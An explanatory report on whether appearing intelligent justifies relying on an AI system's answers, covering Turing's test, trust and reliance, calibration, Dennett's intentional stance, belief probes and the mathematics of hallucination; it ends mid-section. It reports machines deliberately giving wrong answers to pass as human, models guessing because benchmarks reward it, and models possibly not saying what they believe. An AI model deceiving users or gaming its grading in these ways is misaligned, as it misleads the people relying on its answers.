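# Attributing Intelligence to AI Systems and Relying on Their Answers

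## What it means to call an AI system intelligent, and what it means to rely on it

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the attempt to build machines that do what seems to take thought when people do it. People have long disputed whether such machines deserve to be called intelligent. People now act on the answers AI systems give them, often because the systems seem intelligent. This raises the more practical question of whether that impression is a good reason to act, which is far from obvious.

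Whether a system is intelligent and whether its answers can be relied on are separate questions in the paper that started much of the dispute, Turing's *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). Turing proposed replacing the question "Can machines think?" with a game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with hidden players and has to work out who they are. In the version now known as the Turing test, one player is a machine and the other a person. In Turing's sample exchange, the interrogator asks a player to add 34957 to 70764, and after about thirty seconds the player answers 105621. The correct sum is 105721. The same player then solves a chess problem, mate in one with king and rook.

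Turing does not remark on the wrong sum, and readers will miss it unless they check the addition. The likely explanation comes later in the paper, where he considers the objection that an interrogator could unmask a machine by its "deadly accuracy" in arithmetic. He replies that a machine programmed for the game would "deliberately introduce mistakes" to confuse the interrogator. A machine can therefore do better in this test of intelligence by giving worse answers, so the test does not measure reliability. Three years earlier, Turing had told the London Mathematical Society that "if a machine is expected to be infallible, it cannot also be intelligent" (quoted in Today in Science History's *Alan M. Turing Quotes*).

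Later contests bore him out. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) reports that the program that won the first Loebner Prize, a public Turing test held in 1991, misled its interrogators partly by imitating human typing errors. Cameron Jones, Ben Bergen and colleagues have since run the test with modern chatbots and nearly 500 people, a study summarised in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* (2026). Without any further training, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was picked as the human 73% of the time when the researchers had instructed it to play a particular human character, and 36% of the time when they had not. Bergen said the models won by making mistakes as a person would, rather than by showing what they knew.

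The test can still be evidence of intelligence, because choosing a believable mistake takes some ability. Turing expected that a faulty machine would give itself away by making the wrong kind of mistake. But this ability doesn't help someone who needs the correct sum.

### Intelligence, mental states and consciousness

In this report, attributing intelligence to a system means judging that it can reason, know, plan or solve problems. Attributing mental states to it means describing it as having beliefs, desires or intentions. A program that finds the roots of Turing's equation x² − 40x − 11 = 0 can solve a problem, but saying so does not imply that it wants the roots. People can also talk about what a program "believes" just to predict its behavior, which the philosopher Daniel Dennett calls taking the intentional stance. The word "know" could fit both categories, since on most philosophical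 accounts whoever knows something also believes it. Here it means only that the system can produce and use correct information.

Whether a system is conscious, meaning whether it feels anything, is a separate question and not at issue here. Turing addressed it because the surgeon Geoffrey Jefferson had argued in 1949 that no machine equals a brain until it writes a sonnet out of emotions it has felt. Turing answered that, taken to the extreme, this standard would leave each of us unsure whether anyone else thinks. He granted that consciousness is mysterious but did not believe we had to solve the mystery before deciding whether machines can think. Consciousness is even easier to set aside when deciding whether to rely on a system, because a sum is right or wrong whether or not the system computing it feels anything.

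Even the judgement that a system is intelligent is harder to support than it looks. In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) borrow cognitive science's distinction between performance, how a system does on a task, and competence, the underlying ability. Performance is evidence of competence, but further facts can overturn that evidence. A model may pass an exam because the questions were in its training data, or because a superficial pattern happened to match the right answers. It may also fail for reasons unrelated to the ability being tested. In *Six misconceptions about large language models*, Lin (2026) recommends asking which concrete tasks a system performs reliably, and treating that as a separate question from whether it is an agent with its own beliefs and desires.

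### Reliance and trust

Reliance means believing an answer, or acting on it, without checking it independently. Trust also involves depending on people's good will towards us, as Annette Baier argues in *Trust and Antitrust* (1986). When we merely rely on people, we may be depending on their habits, fears or self-interest. If somebody has poisoned food at the local shop, its customers may stop trusting and still have to buy there, counting on the new security guards and the shopkeeper's concern for profits. Kant's neighbours used his regular habits as a clock. Baier observes that if he had slept in one day, they might have been disappointed in him, but he would not have betrayed them.

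A 2023 article in The Conversation makes the same point. You may rightly feel betrayed if a friend promises to water your tulips and carelessly lets them die, but not if an automatic sprinkler fails. The article emphasizes responsibility more than good will. A person who tells you that it is raining vouches for the claim, but on this view ChatGPT doesn't vouch for anything it says. "Trust" here means relying on another party and also expecting it to take responsibility, so that failure counts as a betrayal.

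Philosophers disagree about whether anyone can trust a machine in this sense. Durán and Pozzi (2025), in *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI*, survey the dispute, treating trust as reliance plus an "extra factor". There is no agreement on what that factor is or whether an AI system could supply it. Rathkopf and Heinrichs (2023), in *Learning to Live with Strange Error*, think that "trustworthy AI" is the wrong goal because it either assumes social capacities that machines lack or encourages people to stop watching them. They also point out that trusting the institutions around a technology is different from trusting the technology, just as trusting a prison system is different from trusting a prisoner. This section doesn't need to settle the dispute, because whether to act on an answer is a question about reliance.

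Researchers who run experiments on how people work with machines use "trust" and "reliance" differently. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) explains that in this research trust is an attitude and reliance is a choice about what to do, so it makes sense to speak of trusting a sprinkler. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) cites experimental evidence that the complexity and uncertainty of a task change how far people rely on an AI system but not how far they trust it. Reliance is therefore better measured by recording what people do than by asking how much they trust the system.

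### Reliability belongs to a class of questions

Reliability, roughly as Rathkopf and Heinrichs define it, is how often a model is right within a given distribution of test data. The words "within a given distribution" are easy to read past. Imagine a system that gets 95 of every 100 questions about national capitals right, and 50 of every 100 about the year in which some small town opened its library. If a share *p* of a person's questions concerns capitals and the rest concern libraries, the overall reliability is

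0.95*p* + 0.50(1 − *p*).

If a system correctly answers 95% of questions about capitals and 50% of questions about libraries, a traveller who asks 900 questions about capitals and 100 about libraries gets 855 + 50 = 905 right answers out of 1,000, or 90.5%. A local historian who asks them in the opposite proportion gets 95 + 450 = 545, or 54.5%. Both figures accurately describe the same system, but neither helps the traveller judge an answer about one particular library, which has a 50% chance of being right.

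A question can belong to several classes, and a system may have a different score on each, so it can be unclear which score applies. "When did the library open?" is a history question, a short factual question and a question about an obscure place. The difficulty is smaller for a system that does one thing. Beisbart (2026), in *Epistemology of Artificial Intelligence*, gives the example of AlphaFold 2, a program that predicts the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. It has made more than 200 million predictions, and comparisons with data indicate that a high fraction are highly accurate. Beisbart thinks this record justifies believing the next prediction, or at least treating it as an excellent approximation, whether or not AlphaFold 2 understands protein folding. A general chatbot's record is harder to use because it covers whatever other people happened to ask.

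### Language models, hallucination and calibration

Most chatbots are built on a large language model (LLM), a neural network trained to predict text and then trained further to answer questions and carry out tasks. The network is a very large set of adjustable numbers, or weights. In the opening stage, pretraining, developers feed it an enormous body of writing, often trillions of words, cut into tokens (words or pieces of words). At each point the network computes the probability of every possible next token given the ones before it:

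P(tokenᵢ | token₁, token₂, …, tokenᵢ₋₁).

After "To be or not to", for instance, the model should give "be" a high probability. When its prediction is off, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to make the token that actually came next more probable. To write, the model repeatedly picks a token and adds it to the text. Pretraining alone produces what Millière and Buckner describe as a completion engine, which is good at continuing a text plausibly but bad at following instructions. Developers therefore train it further, first on examples of prompts with good responses and then on human rankings of its answers. Lin stresses that this later training changes the same weights that hold the model's knowledge and skills, rather than adding a separate filter that could be removed.

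Training a model to predict words does not show that it can do nothing else. Millière and Buckner call this mistaken inference the "redescription fallacy". Still, the training objective guarantees very little, because pretraining favours probable text, which can be false. The answer a user sees also depends partly on chance. The model produces a distribution over possible continuations and, as Lin explains, a given answer is one sample from it, drawn under settings that the product's makers choose, so the same question may get a different answer tomorrow. The makers may also connect the model to a search engine or a calculator, so a reliability figure applies to the whole product in a particular configuration.

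Hallucination is the usual name for a plausible false statement that a language model presents as fact. For example, a model hallucinates if it says without qualification that a library opened in 1923 when it opened in 1931. If it marks 1923 as a guess, the date is still wrong, but the reader has some warning.

A system is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. The imaginary system above would be calibrated if it attached 95% to each capital and 50% to each library, and the traveller would then know which answers to look up. But it would also be calibrated over the traveller's thousand questions if it attached 90.5% to every answer, which would not help the traveller decide which ones to doubt. Calibration, like reliability, depends on the questions. Rathkopf and Heinrichs recall a well-known photograph of a panda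 that an image classifier labelled a gibbon with 99% probability after researchers had altered the picture almost imperceptibly. One such error proves little, since a calibrated system should get one in a hundred answers wrong at that level. But the researchers designed the alteration to cause the error, and 99% confidence is a very poor guide to accuracy on pictures altered in this way.

### Four conditions for relying on an answer

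Suppose someone grants that a system is intelligent. More has to hold before its answer to a particular question is safe to rely on. The following list is this report's own way of ordering the matter and not an established scheme:

- the system is competent in the subject;
- it is right on this question;
- it says what it has worked out;
- the user can tell when the other three conditions hold.

"Right" here describes the result the system reaches, which may differ from the one it displays. Judging the system intelligent is mostly relevant to its competence, and even then only loosely, since a system can be clever in general and poor at the subject in question. Each condition can fail while the others hold.

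Competence depends on the subject. Durán and Pozzi remark that one might trust a physician with prescriptions but not with car repairs. Suppose the physician hears your car fail to start and honestly guesses that the battery is flat. The guess is right, and you knew it was a guess, but it would still be unwise to consult the same physician about the brakes, because the physician isn't competent with cars. *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations* (2026) accordingly separates warrant, the support for relying on a particular recommendation, from whether the recommendation is correct.

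A competent source can also be wrong on a particular question. Rathkopf and Heinrichs borrow an example from the philosopher Paul Humphreys, in which Roger sorts photographs of cubes and is nearly always right, until he looks at a cube and calls it a hippopotamus. Roger is sincere, and anyone looking at the picture can see the error. Humphreys thinks that such a strange mistake should also weaken the confidence we had in Roger's beliefs about cubes. That seems right. If so, a bizarre enough mistake on one question is a reason to doubt competence in the whole subject, which makes the conditions harder to separate in the evidence than in a definition.

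Turing's machine is an example of a system that does not report what it has worked out, if it computes a sum as 105721 but types 105621. It is good at arithmetic and has the right answer, and an interrogator can catch the discrepancy by doing the sum on paper. Turing distinguished "errors of functioning", in which a fault makes a machine depart from its design, from "errors of conclusion", in which its output is false. This machine makes an error of conclusion, since its output is false even though it works exactly as its programmers intended. We need not assume that it wishes to deceive, only that the program reached one number and printed another.

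The user's position can be compared to that of a psychiatric patient. Durán and Pozzi cite Zholia Alemi, who practised as a psychiatrist for more than twenty years without any medical qualification, and whose patients very likely thought she was a competent professional. If a qualified psychiatrist worked in the next room and gave sound, sincere advice, a patient who knew nothing about either one's training would have the same grounds for believing both. A patient who saw the qualified psychiatrist would do well, but only by luck.

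Users of AI systems are often in that patient's position, and explanations and citations do not reliably help. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* cites studies in which explanations made people rely more on a system's recommendations without making them better at telling correct ones from incorrect ones. According to research reviewed in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, citations can raise trust even when they provide weak support, although access to the sources may help people spot wrong answers. Presumably it helps those who read the sources, and they are then no longer relying on the system for that answer.

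## The chess computer: predicting a machine by assuming that its beliefs are true

People who can't inspect how a machine works often predict its behaviour by asking what it knows and what it is trying to achieve. Daniel Dennett turned this habit into a theory, with a chess-playing computer as his main example. The theory is relevant to relying on a machine's answers because people who predict this way start by assuming that most of the machine's beliefs are true. If that assumption is reasonable for predicting a machine, it may seem just as reasonable to believe what the machine tells us.

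### Three ways to predict a move

In *Intentional Systems*, Dennett (1971) describes three strategies, or stances, that an opponent could use to predict a chess computer's next move. From the physical stance, the opponent applies the laws of nature to the machine's physical state, tracing the energy through the circuits until the printer types a move. This would work in principle, but the calculation is too long to carry out. From the design stance, the opponent follows the program's instructions by hand and assumes that every part works as designed. Most of us take this stance towards an alarm clock when we expect it to ring at the set hour, whether it runs on a spring or a battery. Dennett thought that the best chess computers of 1971 were already too complex for even their designers to predict from the design stance.

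In the remaining stance, the intentional stance, the opponent assumes that the program is well designed as well as in working order, and expects it to make the most rational move. "Intentional" is a technical term for states that are about something, as a belief can be about the weather. To find the most rational move, the opponent considers the machine's goals, such as checkmate and winning pieces, the rules and the position, and whatever information or misinformation the machine has. Dennett (1981) gives the general procedure in *True Believers*. The predictor decides to treat the object as a rational agent, works out which beliefs and desires it ought to have given its situation and purpose, and predicts that it will act to further its goals in the light of those beliefs.

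One of his examples is a chess computer that will not take your knight because it knows that it would lose a rook in the play that follows. For example, suppose you are White, with a king on g1, a bishop on g5, a knight on d4 and pawns on f2, g2 and h3 (the letter gives the column and the number gives the row). The computer is Black and has the move, with a king on h8, a rook on a4 and pawns on f7, g6 and h7. The rook can take your undefended knight, but your bishop would then move to f6 and attack the king and the rook at once. The king would have to move to g8, and your bishop would take the rook. A knight is usually counted as worth three pawns and a rook five, so the computer would suffer a net loss of two pawns' worth. If you assume that the computer has the position right, wants to keep its pieces and sees your bishop's reply, you can predict that it will leave the knight alone.

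You can make this prediction without knowing anything about the program, which is both the appeal and the weakness of the stance. The program would lose its rook only on the fourth single move: rook takes knight, bishop gives check, king steps aside, bishop takes rook. A program that looked three single moves ahead and then counted the pieces would calculate that it was a knight up, and would take the knight. Dennett calls such predictions "very precarious". They depend on guesses about the machine's goals and information, and they fail if the design is poor or if you can't find the best move yourself. He credits the programmers for the predictions coming true often enough to be useful.

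In 1971 Dennett thought it hardly mattered whether the computer really believes anything about your knight. The predictions are the same, he wrote, whether we call its states beliefs, belief-analogues or "Intentional whatnots". Ten years later he made the stronger claim that if the strategy predicts a system's behaviour reliably and in great detail, the system is a believer in the fullest sense.

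### Why the stance seems to support reliance

To use the intentional stance, we need a rule for deciding what a system believes, since we can't look beliefs up. Dennett proposes attributing to the system all the truths relevant to its interests that its experience so far has made available. By this rule, a chess computer believes that your knight is on d4. Including only relevant truths keeps the list manageable. Dennett remarks that he doesn't usually know the ratio of people wearing spectacles to people wearing trousers in a room he is in, though he could easily find out.

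False beliefs are harder to attribute, because we have to explain how each one arose, and the explanation consists mostly of true beliefs. Someone may wrongly believe there is a snake on the barstool because he rightly believes that he seems to see one, that he is in a bar, and that the stool is less than a yard away. Dennett guesses that the rule would account for more than 90% of a person's beliefs, although he doubts that people could agree on how to count them.

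Dennett held that the concept of belief applies to a system only if most of what it believes is true. He had already added that a system that can talk counts as stating its beliefs only if it believes most of what it asserts. Together these conditions seem to justify relying on the system's answers, since it probably believes what it asserts, and what it believes is probably true. Dennett was analysing the concept of belief, not advising computer users, but anyone who accepts that a chatbot has beliefs could easily draw this conclusion.

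Donald Davidson reached a similar view by thinking about how to understand a stranger's language. Suppose a speaker of an unknown language says the same sentence whenever it rains. You can guess that the sentence means "it is raining", but only by assuming that the speaker has noticed the rain and is right about it. If you allowed that the speaker might be wrong about nearly everything, the sentence could mean anything. An interpreter must therefore take most of a subject's beliefs to be true and reasonable, a rule known as the principle of charity.

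Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, adapt this principle to language models. For a pattern of activity inside a model to count as a belief, they argue, it must be coherent, work the same way across subjects, and influence what the model writes. It must also mark sentences as true or false with reasonable accuracy on questions where we expect the model to have true beliefs. They require accuracy because they introduce beliefs to explain why language models perform so well, and if a model represented the world badly, something else would have to explain its success.

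Researchers look for such patterns with a probe, a small separate program that receives the model's internal numbers, but not the sentence, and predicts whether the model treats the sentence as true. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell built probes that did this with impressive accuracy. The philosophers Levinstein and Herrmann then noticed that the test sentences included "Paris is the capital of France" but no negations, such as "Paris is not the capital of France". When they added negated sentences to a set of common facts, the probes' accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, about what guessing would achieve on an even mix of true and false sentences. The probes had therefore detected something other than what the model took to be true.

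### From predicting a machine to believing it

Before you made any prediction, you knew from studying the chess position that taking the knight loses a rook. You attributed that belief to the computer because it was true. But someone who wants to rely on a machine doesn't know the truth and hopes to learn it from the machine. A rule of attributing the relevant truths is no use to them, because they would first have to know what those truths are.

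A weaker player can also reason in reverse, from the program's moves to facts about the position. If a strong program leaves a piece alone, someone who sees nothing wrong with taking it may conclude that there is a catch. This inference is sensible, and it relies on the program. Evidence that the program plays well, such as its results against strong opponents, supports the inference, whereas the intentional stance only assumes good play. Dennett acknowledges this when he observes that we begin with a high regard for a chess computer's rationality and lower our estimate as its play reveals flaws.

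The fact that most of a system's beliefs are true doesn't help much either, because a good overall rate can hide a poor one where it matters, as with the questions about capitals and libraries. Many of a person's true beliefs are about things like furniture, on which people seldom ask for advice. Herrmann and Levinstein say an interpreter should assume that a foreign speaker is right about whether there are chairs in the room, but not about monetary policy or quantum computing. They likewise restrict their accuracy test to settled facts that the researchers already know, so it has to leave out claims such as "Keynesian economics is broadly correct". These are among the claims on which people would most like to know what a model believes.

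Testing on settled facts has a further problem. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that sentences that are true and settled are usually also believed by most Westerners and easy to verify online. A pattern that tracked popular opinion would therefore pass the test, but it would mislead anyone who used it on a question that most people get wrong.

The chess computer's beliefs also concern only chess, and it uses them to beat its opponent. Dennett notes that its choice of move may depend on what information it has about the opponent, such as an inability to see four moves ahead. If you swap sides in the position above, so that the computer is White and has just put its knight on d4, the undefended knight could be bait, provided the program takes account of your shortsightedness. It would then be a mistake to treat the move as a sign that the knight was free. Taking the intentional stance would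 protect you, because you would ask what the computer stood to gain. The better it plays, the more reason you have to be cautious. The same program might give excellent advice if someone set it to analyse games, but then its purpose would be different.

Even the expectation that a system's beliefs are mostly true depends on what its design is for. For living things, Dennett bases this expectation on natural selection, because a creature that was wrong about most things would not survive long. In *Dennett on Intentional Systems*, a paper from an exchange of around 1980, Stich (2011) replies that selection favours useful beliefs, which need not be true. An animal that falls ill after eating one food may do well to treat everything similar as poisonous. If it avoids twenty kinds of berry and only one is harmful, it has nineteen false beliefs about berries but has lost very little. An observer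 could predict very accurately what the animal will eat, but shouldn't rely on its beliefs about which berries are edible.

The thermostat is an even simpler case. John McCarthy, the computer scientist who coined the term "artificial intelligence", argued in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979) that a thermostat can believe that the room is too cold, too hot or about right. He admitted that we can understand how a thermostat works without ascribing beliefs to it, but thought that such a simple case made it clearer what ascribing a belief involves. Dennett likewise describes the thermostat as turning off the boiler as soon as it "comes to believe" that the room is warm enough.

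Many people think that attributing beliefs to a thermostat goes too far. *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* suggests that we should speak of beliefs only when doing so connects events that otherwise have little in common. A thermostat's switching has one simple physical explanation, so mentioning beliefs adds nothing. A chess computer may decline to take a piece in thousands of positions that look different, and "it saw that it would lose a rook" explains them all. This seems a good reason to treat the two machines differently, although it has little to do with which is right more often.

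People rely on thermostats more readily than on many cleverer machines, and with good reason. Thermostats have a narrow job, manufacturers test them, and anyone in the room will notice if it gets cold. But a thermostat fixed above a radiator will "believe" that the room is warm while people shiver across the room, because it responds to the air around its sensor. Its record in other places doesn't show how it will behave there.

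### How the stance handles mistakes

Dennett's theory starts by assuming true beliefs and good reasoning, so it needs a way to handle error. He uses the physical stance to explain breakdowns, such as a computer that doesn't answer because it is unplugged or full of flood water. If the machine is in working order but reasons badly, he falls back on the design stance and predicts its behaviour from what he knows of how it works. This roughly matches Turing's distinction between errors of functioning and errors of conclusion.

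We are slow to make this retreat. When someone's behaviour surprises us, Dennett says, we first suppose that they didn't hear, don't know English or wanted something else, and only later question their rationality. This habit is harmless in conversation, but it is a poor way to judge whether to rely on a source, because a user can blame almost any wrong answer on missing information, and one who always does so will never lower their estimate of the system.

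Stephen Stich thinks that Dennett has also misdescribed what people do. When a boy at a lemonade stand gives Stich two cents too little in change, Stich assumes that the boy is not yet very good at sums, rather than that he is cheating or thinks quarters are worth 23 cents. People readily accept that a believer can miscalculate, but an ideally rational believer never would. An ideal reasoner would also believe everything that follows from its beliefs, and people don't. Stich imagines Oscar, a safety engineer whose data implied an equation that any competent colleague would have recognised as a sign of danger. Oscar had all the relevant data but didn't believe the equation. Nobody could have known that the data implied it, because a mathematician proved the necessary theorem only six months after the explosion. An AI system trained on every relevant document could likewise lack an important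 belief that those documents imply.

Dennett answered in *Making Sense of Ourselves* (1981). Suppose the lemonade costs 12 cents and the boy gives 11 cents change from a quarter. We expect him to look surprised when we point this out, apologise, and hand over two more cents, because we take him to believe that 25 − 12 = 13 and to want to be honest. So the stance still predicts most of what he does. But Dennett denied that there must be a precise and coherent account of what the boy believed while he counted out the wrong coins. To explain the slip itself, we have to look at how his mind or brain works.

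Dennett acknowledged that people predict each other's lapses. In passages that Stich quotes, he gave the example of a chess player who will forget about your knight once you move your queen. He regarded such forecasts as rough generalisations from experience, which would become predictions from the design or physical stance if anyone supported them rigorously. He also resisted building a permitted number of errors into the concept of belief, which he compared to adding a rule to chess that a game with no more than *k* illegal moves is still legal. Elsewhere he accepted that we correct our attributions as we learn about people's habits, but insisted that the assumption of rationality comes first.

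Stich prefers to drop the ideal and holds that we understand other people by comparing them with ourselves. We can therefore describe familiar mistakes easily, and we fail to understand someone only when they reason in a way that we can't imagine reasoning. I think Stich has the stronger argument about the lemonade seller, but the two philosophers agree on the point that matters most for reliance, which is that we can't learn when a source will go wrong by assuming that it is rational. We need experience of that source or knowledge of how it works. Stich's account also suggests why machines might be harder to judge than children. We know from our own schooling where a boy is likely to make mistakes in subtraction, but we have no experience of being a language model.

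### Do language models have beliefs?

Unlike the chess computer, language models make assertions, so people have to decide whether to believe them. Philosophers disagree about whether there are any beliefs behind those assertions. In 2022 the AI researcher Murray Shanahan urged caution, writing that a bare-bones language model "doesn't 'really' know anything" because all it fundamentally does is predict sequences. This is the redescription fallacy again. Herrmann and Levinstein, who quote the passage, reply that evolution selected people for reproducing, and people keep track of the truth about some things as a by-product. A model trained to predict text might do the same.

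Another board game provides some evidence for this. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2026) describes an experiment in which Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a model on lists of moves from Othello, without giving it the rules or showing it a board. The model learned to produce legal moves, and probes could read from its internal activity whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7%. The researchers also left one of Othello's four possible opening moves out of the training, and the model played equally well in games that began with it, which memorising games would not explain. The model evidently carried information about the board, though Othello moves follow strict rules and most writing is less orderly.

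A system can carry information without having beliefs. On the view that Goldstein and Levinstein call interpretationism, which they trace to Dennett and Davidson, a system has beliefs and desires if they best explain sufficiently complex behaviour. Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald brought this view into a debate about whether language models resemble libraries, which pass on what other people wrote, or librarians, who can say something themselves. They noted that a model sometimes makes up a new name for something new, and that it can't have borrowed the name's meaning from an earlier author because none had used it. As Goldstein and Levinstein summarise the argument, some outputs of this kind can be meaningful only if the model is a genuine speaker. Even if that is right, it doesn't show that the model is reliable, since a careless librarian can be less dependable than a good library.

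Goldstein and Levinstein find the strongest behavioural evidence in coding agents, language models that can use tools to edit files and run programs. Such an agent breaks a task into parts, writes the code, tests it and changes its plan when something fails. It is natural to say that the agent believes the bug is in a certain file and wants to fix it. But they note that the user sets its goals, that it starts each session without memories of the last, and that its behaviour may reflect a mix of influences from training and instructions rather than one coherent set of desires. They conclude that it is still an open question whether coding agents have beliefs and desires.

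Goldstein and Levinstein consider instability the most serious threat to attributing beliefs and desires to a model. Shanahan and others have observed that a small change in the wording of a question can produce very different behaviour, so it is hard to say what the model believes. Goldstein and Levinstein suggest two possible replies. Perhaps each conversation creates a separate agent with its own beliefs and desires. Or perhaps one stable goal, such as pleasing the user, explains all the different answers, and the model doesn't always say what it believes.

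Either reply might preserve the claim that language models have beliefs, but both make it harder to rely on the models' answers. If every conversation creates a new agent, a good answer yesterday is weaker evidence about the agent answering today. If the answers vary because the model says things it doesn't believe, its beliefs could all be true and still not help the person asking. Dennett's argument from assertion to truth works only if the system is usually sincere, and the second reply abandons that assumption.

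With people, there is a way to encourage sincerity. Herrmann and Levinstein describe a payment scheme in which someone states a probability *x* for a claim and receives 1 − (1 − *x*)² dollars if it is true and 1 − *x*² dollars if it is false. If the person's real degree of belief is *p*, the payment they should expect is

*p*[1 − (1 − *x*)²] + (1 − *p*)(1 − *x*²) = 1 − *p*(1 − *p*) − (*x* − *p*)².

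Only the last term depends on what they say, and it costs them nothing if *x* = *p*. Anyone who wants as much money as possible should therefore report exactly what they believe. A language model can't collect the money, and there is no reason to think it would care about being paid. This is partly why Herrmann and Levinstein want to look for beliefs inside the model. Negation caused trouble for the early probes, which gives some idea of how difficult that is.

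DeVita (2026), in *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?*, objects to the whole approach, which he calls interpretivism, because he thinks it ascribes too much. Saying that a robot vacuum cleaner takes its route because it wants to clean the flat, or that the chess computer Deep Blue knows how to play chess, may fit the machine's behaviour and still be wrong about what is happening inside it. He argues that words such as "know" and "believe" carry assumptions about human psychology that may not hold for a machine. Such words also affect what people do. A New Yorker who tells a visitor that he knows the way to the Guggenheim Museum is inviting the visitor to follow him.

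Defenders of the intentional stance can reply that they never claimed to describe the machinery, a point Dennett also makes in his remark about "whatnots". As a compromise, the philosopher David Chalmers says that systems we can interpret this way have "quasi-beliefs" and "quasi-desires", without committing himself to their having a full psychology. DeVita finds such explanations hollow and proposes diagrams that avoid psychological words. In his diagram for something like knowledge, a query leads to an information base and then to an output. The diagram for something like belief adds a number between 0 and 1 for the system's certainty. This vocabulary may well cause less confusion, but a user would still need to check whether the information is correct and the certainty calibrated.

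## An invented date of birth: what language models' errors show

A language model can give a precise answer when it has almost nothing to base it on. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Tauman Kalai's birthday, telling it to reply with a day and month only if it knew. On three attempts it replied "03-07", "15-06" and "01-01". All three were wrong, since Kalai's birthday is in the autumn. Someone who asked only once would have seen a date in the right format, without the conflicting answers that show at least two must be wrong.

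The researchers also asked three chatbots for the title of Kalai's dissertation. ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Llama each made up a different title and gave a different wrong year. DeepSeek and Llama also named the wrong university, Harvard and MIT respectively. Kalai finished the dissertation at Carnegie Mellon in 2001.

People often cite such errors as proof that chatbots have no minds. Knowing where the errors come from helps us judge that argument.

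### Why true training text still produces false statements

Language models repeat false text from the internet, but Kalai and colleagues prove that pretraining would lead to errors even if every sentence in the training text were true. They prove this by comparing the task of writing valid statements with the task of recognising them.

A finite set of plausible statements consists of valid ones, V, and errors, E. The training text contains only valid statements. After pretraining, the model assigns each statement *x* a probability p̂(*x*), and its error rate, err, is the total probability it assigns to the errors.

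Now suppose an examiner tosses a coin. On heads she draws a statement from the same source as the training text, and on tails she picks an error at random. The model has to classify the statement as valid or not. It can do so without further training if we count it as accepting a statement whenever p̂(*x*) is greater than 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors. Let err_class be the share of statements that it classifies wrongly. Then

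err ≥ 2 · err_class − |V|/|E| − δ.

The term |V|/|E| is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right. The last term, δ, measures poor calibration. It is the difference between how much of the model's output lies above the 1/|E| threshold and how much of the training text does.

The factor of 2 arises because the model can fail the examiner's test in two ways, each of which accounts for only half of the test but counts in full towards the model's error rate. The model may accept an error, which means it gives that error a probability above 1/|E| and will sometimes write it. Or it may reject a valid statement, which means it gives too little probability to something people do write. Probabilities have to add up to 1, so the missing probability must go elsewhere. If δ is small, it can't go to the statements above the threshold, and if there are few valid statements, the rejected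 ones can't take much of it either. Most of it therefore goes to errors.

For example, suppose a model has no information about someone's birthday and gives each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365. One date is valid and 364 are errors. Since 1/365 is below the threshold of 1/364, the model rejects every date, including the right one, and gets half of the test wrong. No date is above the threshold, so δ is 0, and the error rate must be at least 2 × ½ − 1/364, or 99.7%. The model's actual error rate, 364/365, is also 99.7%.

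A model that always wrote "I don't know" would avoid these errors, but its output would no longer resemble its training text, and δ would be large. Pretraining pushes δ towards zero, because a model that assigned too much or too little total probability to the statements above the threshold could improve its predictions by scaling those probabilities down or up. As a result, a model learns to state birthdays about as often as people do, whether or not it has learned the date.

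### Facts that appear only once

Most spelling is easy to learn because it follows a pattern, but birthdays follow none, so a model can't work out one it has never seen. To estimate how often this will happen, Kalai and colleagues use a method that goes back to Alan Turing. Imagine a naturalist who has caught 100 butterflies, 20 of which are the only one of their species in her collection. Turing's method puts the chance that her next butterfly belongs to a new species at 20 in 100. If many species have turned up only once, there are probably many more that haven't turned up at all.

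By the same reasoning, if 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least roughly 20% of birthdays wrong. These need not be the birthdays that appeared once, which the model may well have learned. The once-seen birthdays indicate how many of the people it will have to write about never appeared with a birthday. With *N* training examples, a share *s* of facts seen once and 364 wrong dates for each person, the full result is that, with at least 99% probability,

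err ≥ *s* − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ.

For *s* = 0.2, a hundred million examples and perfect calibration, the bound is 0.2 − 0.005 − 0.015 = 0.18. With only ten thousand examples, the third term is about 0.9, which makes the bound negative and therefore useless.

The first section's example of a gap between national capitals and small-town libraries was invented, but this result gives a reason to expect such a gap. National capitals appear many times in the training text, while the year a library opened may appear once, in a local newspaper, or never. A user can often guess which kind of fact a question concerns, and that guess is a better guide to whether the answer is correct than how clever the system seems in general.

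The mathematics has limits. *Innovation* (2026), a follow-up study, points out that the framework this work grew from has no notion of truth apart from the text. It gives the example of a model trained on Wikipedia, which counts as hallucinating whenever it states something that Wikipedia doesn't contain, even if the statement is true. The bound also covers only errors from missing information. It doesn't explain why DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK", since the model was given the whole word.

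### Why later training leaves the guessing in place

The bound applies to pretrained models, and developers could in principle train the guessing out of them. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, says hallucinations are not inevitable, because a model can decline to answer. Kalai and colleagues, most of whom worked at OpenAI, think models keep guessing largely because of how developers grade them. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A random guess at a birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of earning the point, while "I don't know" has none. Nine of the ten popular tests they examined gave no credit for admitting ignorance.

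Some exams for people deduct marks for wrong answers, and the researchers propose doing the same for models and telling them so in the question. The examiner chooses a confidence threshold *t* and deducts *t*/(1 − *t*) points for an error. If the model has a probability *c* of being right, its average score for answering is

*c* − (1 − *c*) · *t*/(1 − *t*),

which is above zero only if *c* is greater than *t*. At a threshold of 0.75, a wrong answer costs 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The 2025 paper misprints this as 2.) A model that is 60% sure would then score 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 on average by answering, and 0 by declining. Ordinary grading gives the same guess an average of 0.6, so the model does better to guess. The table shows the average score for answering at other levels of confidence.

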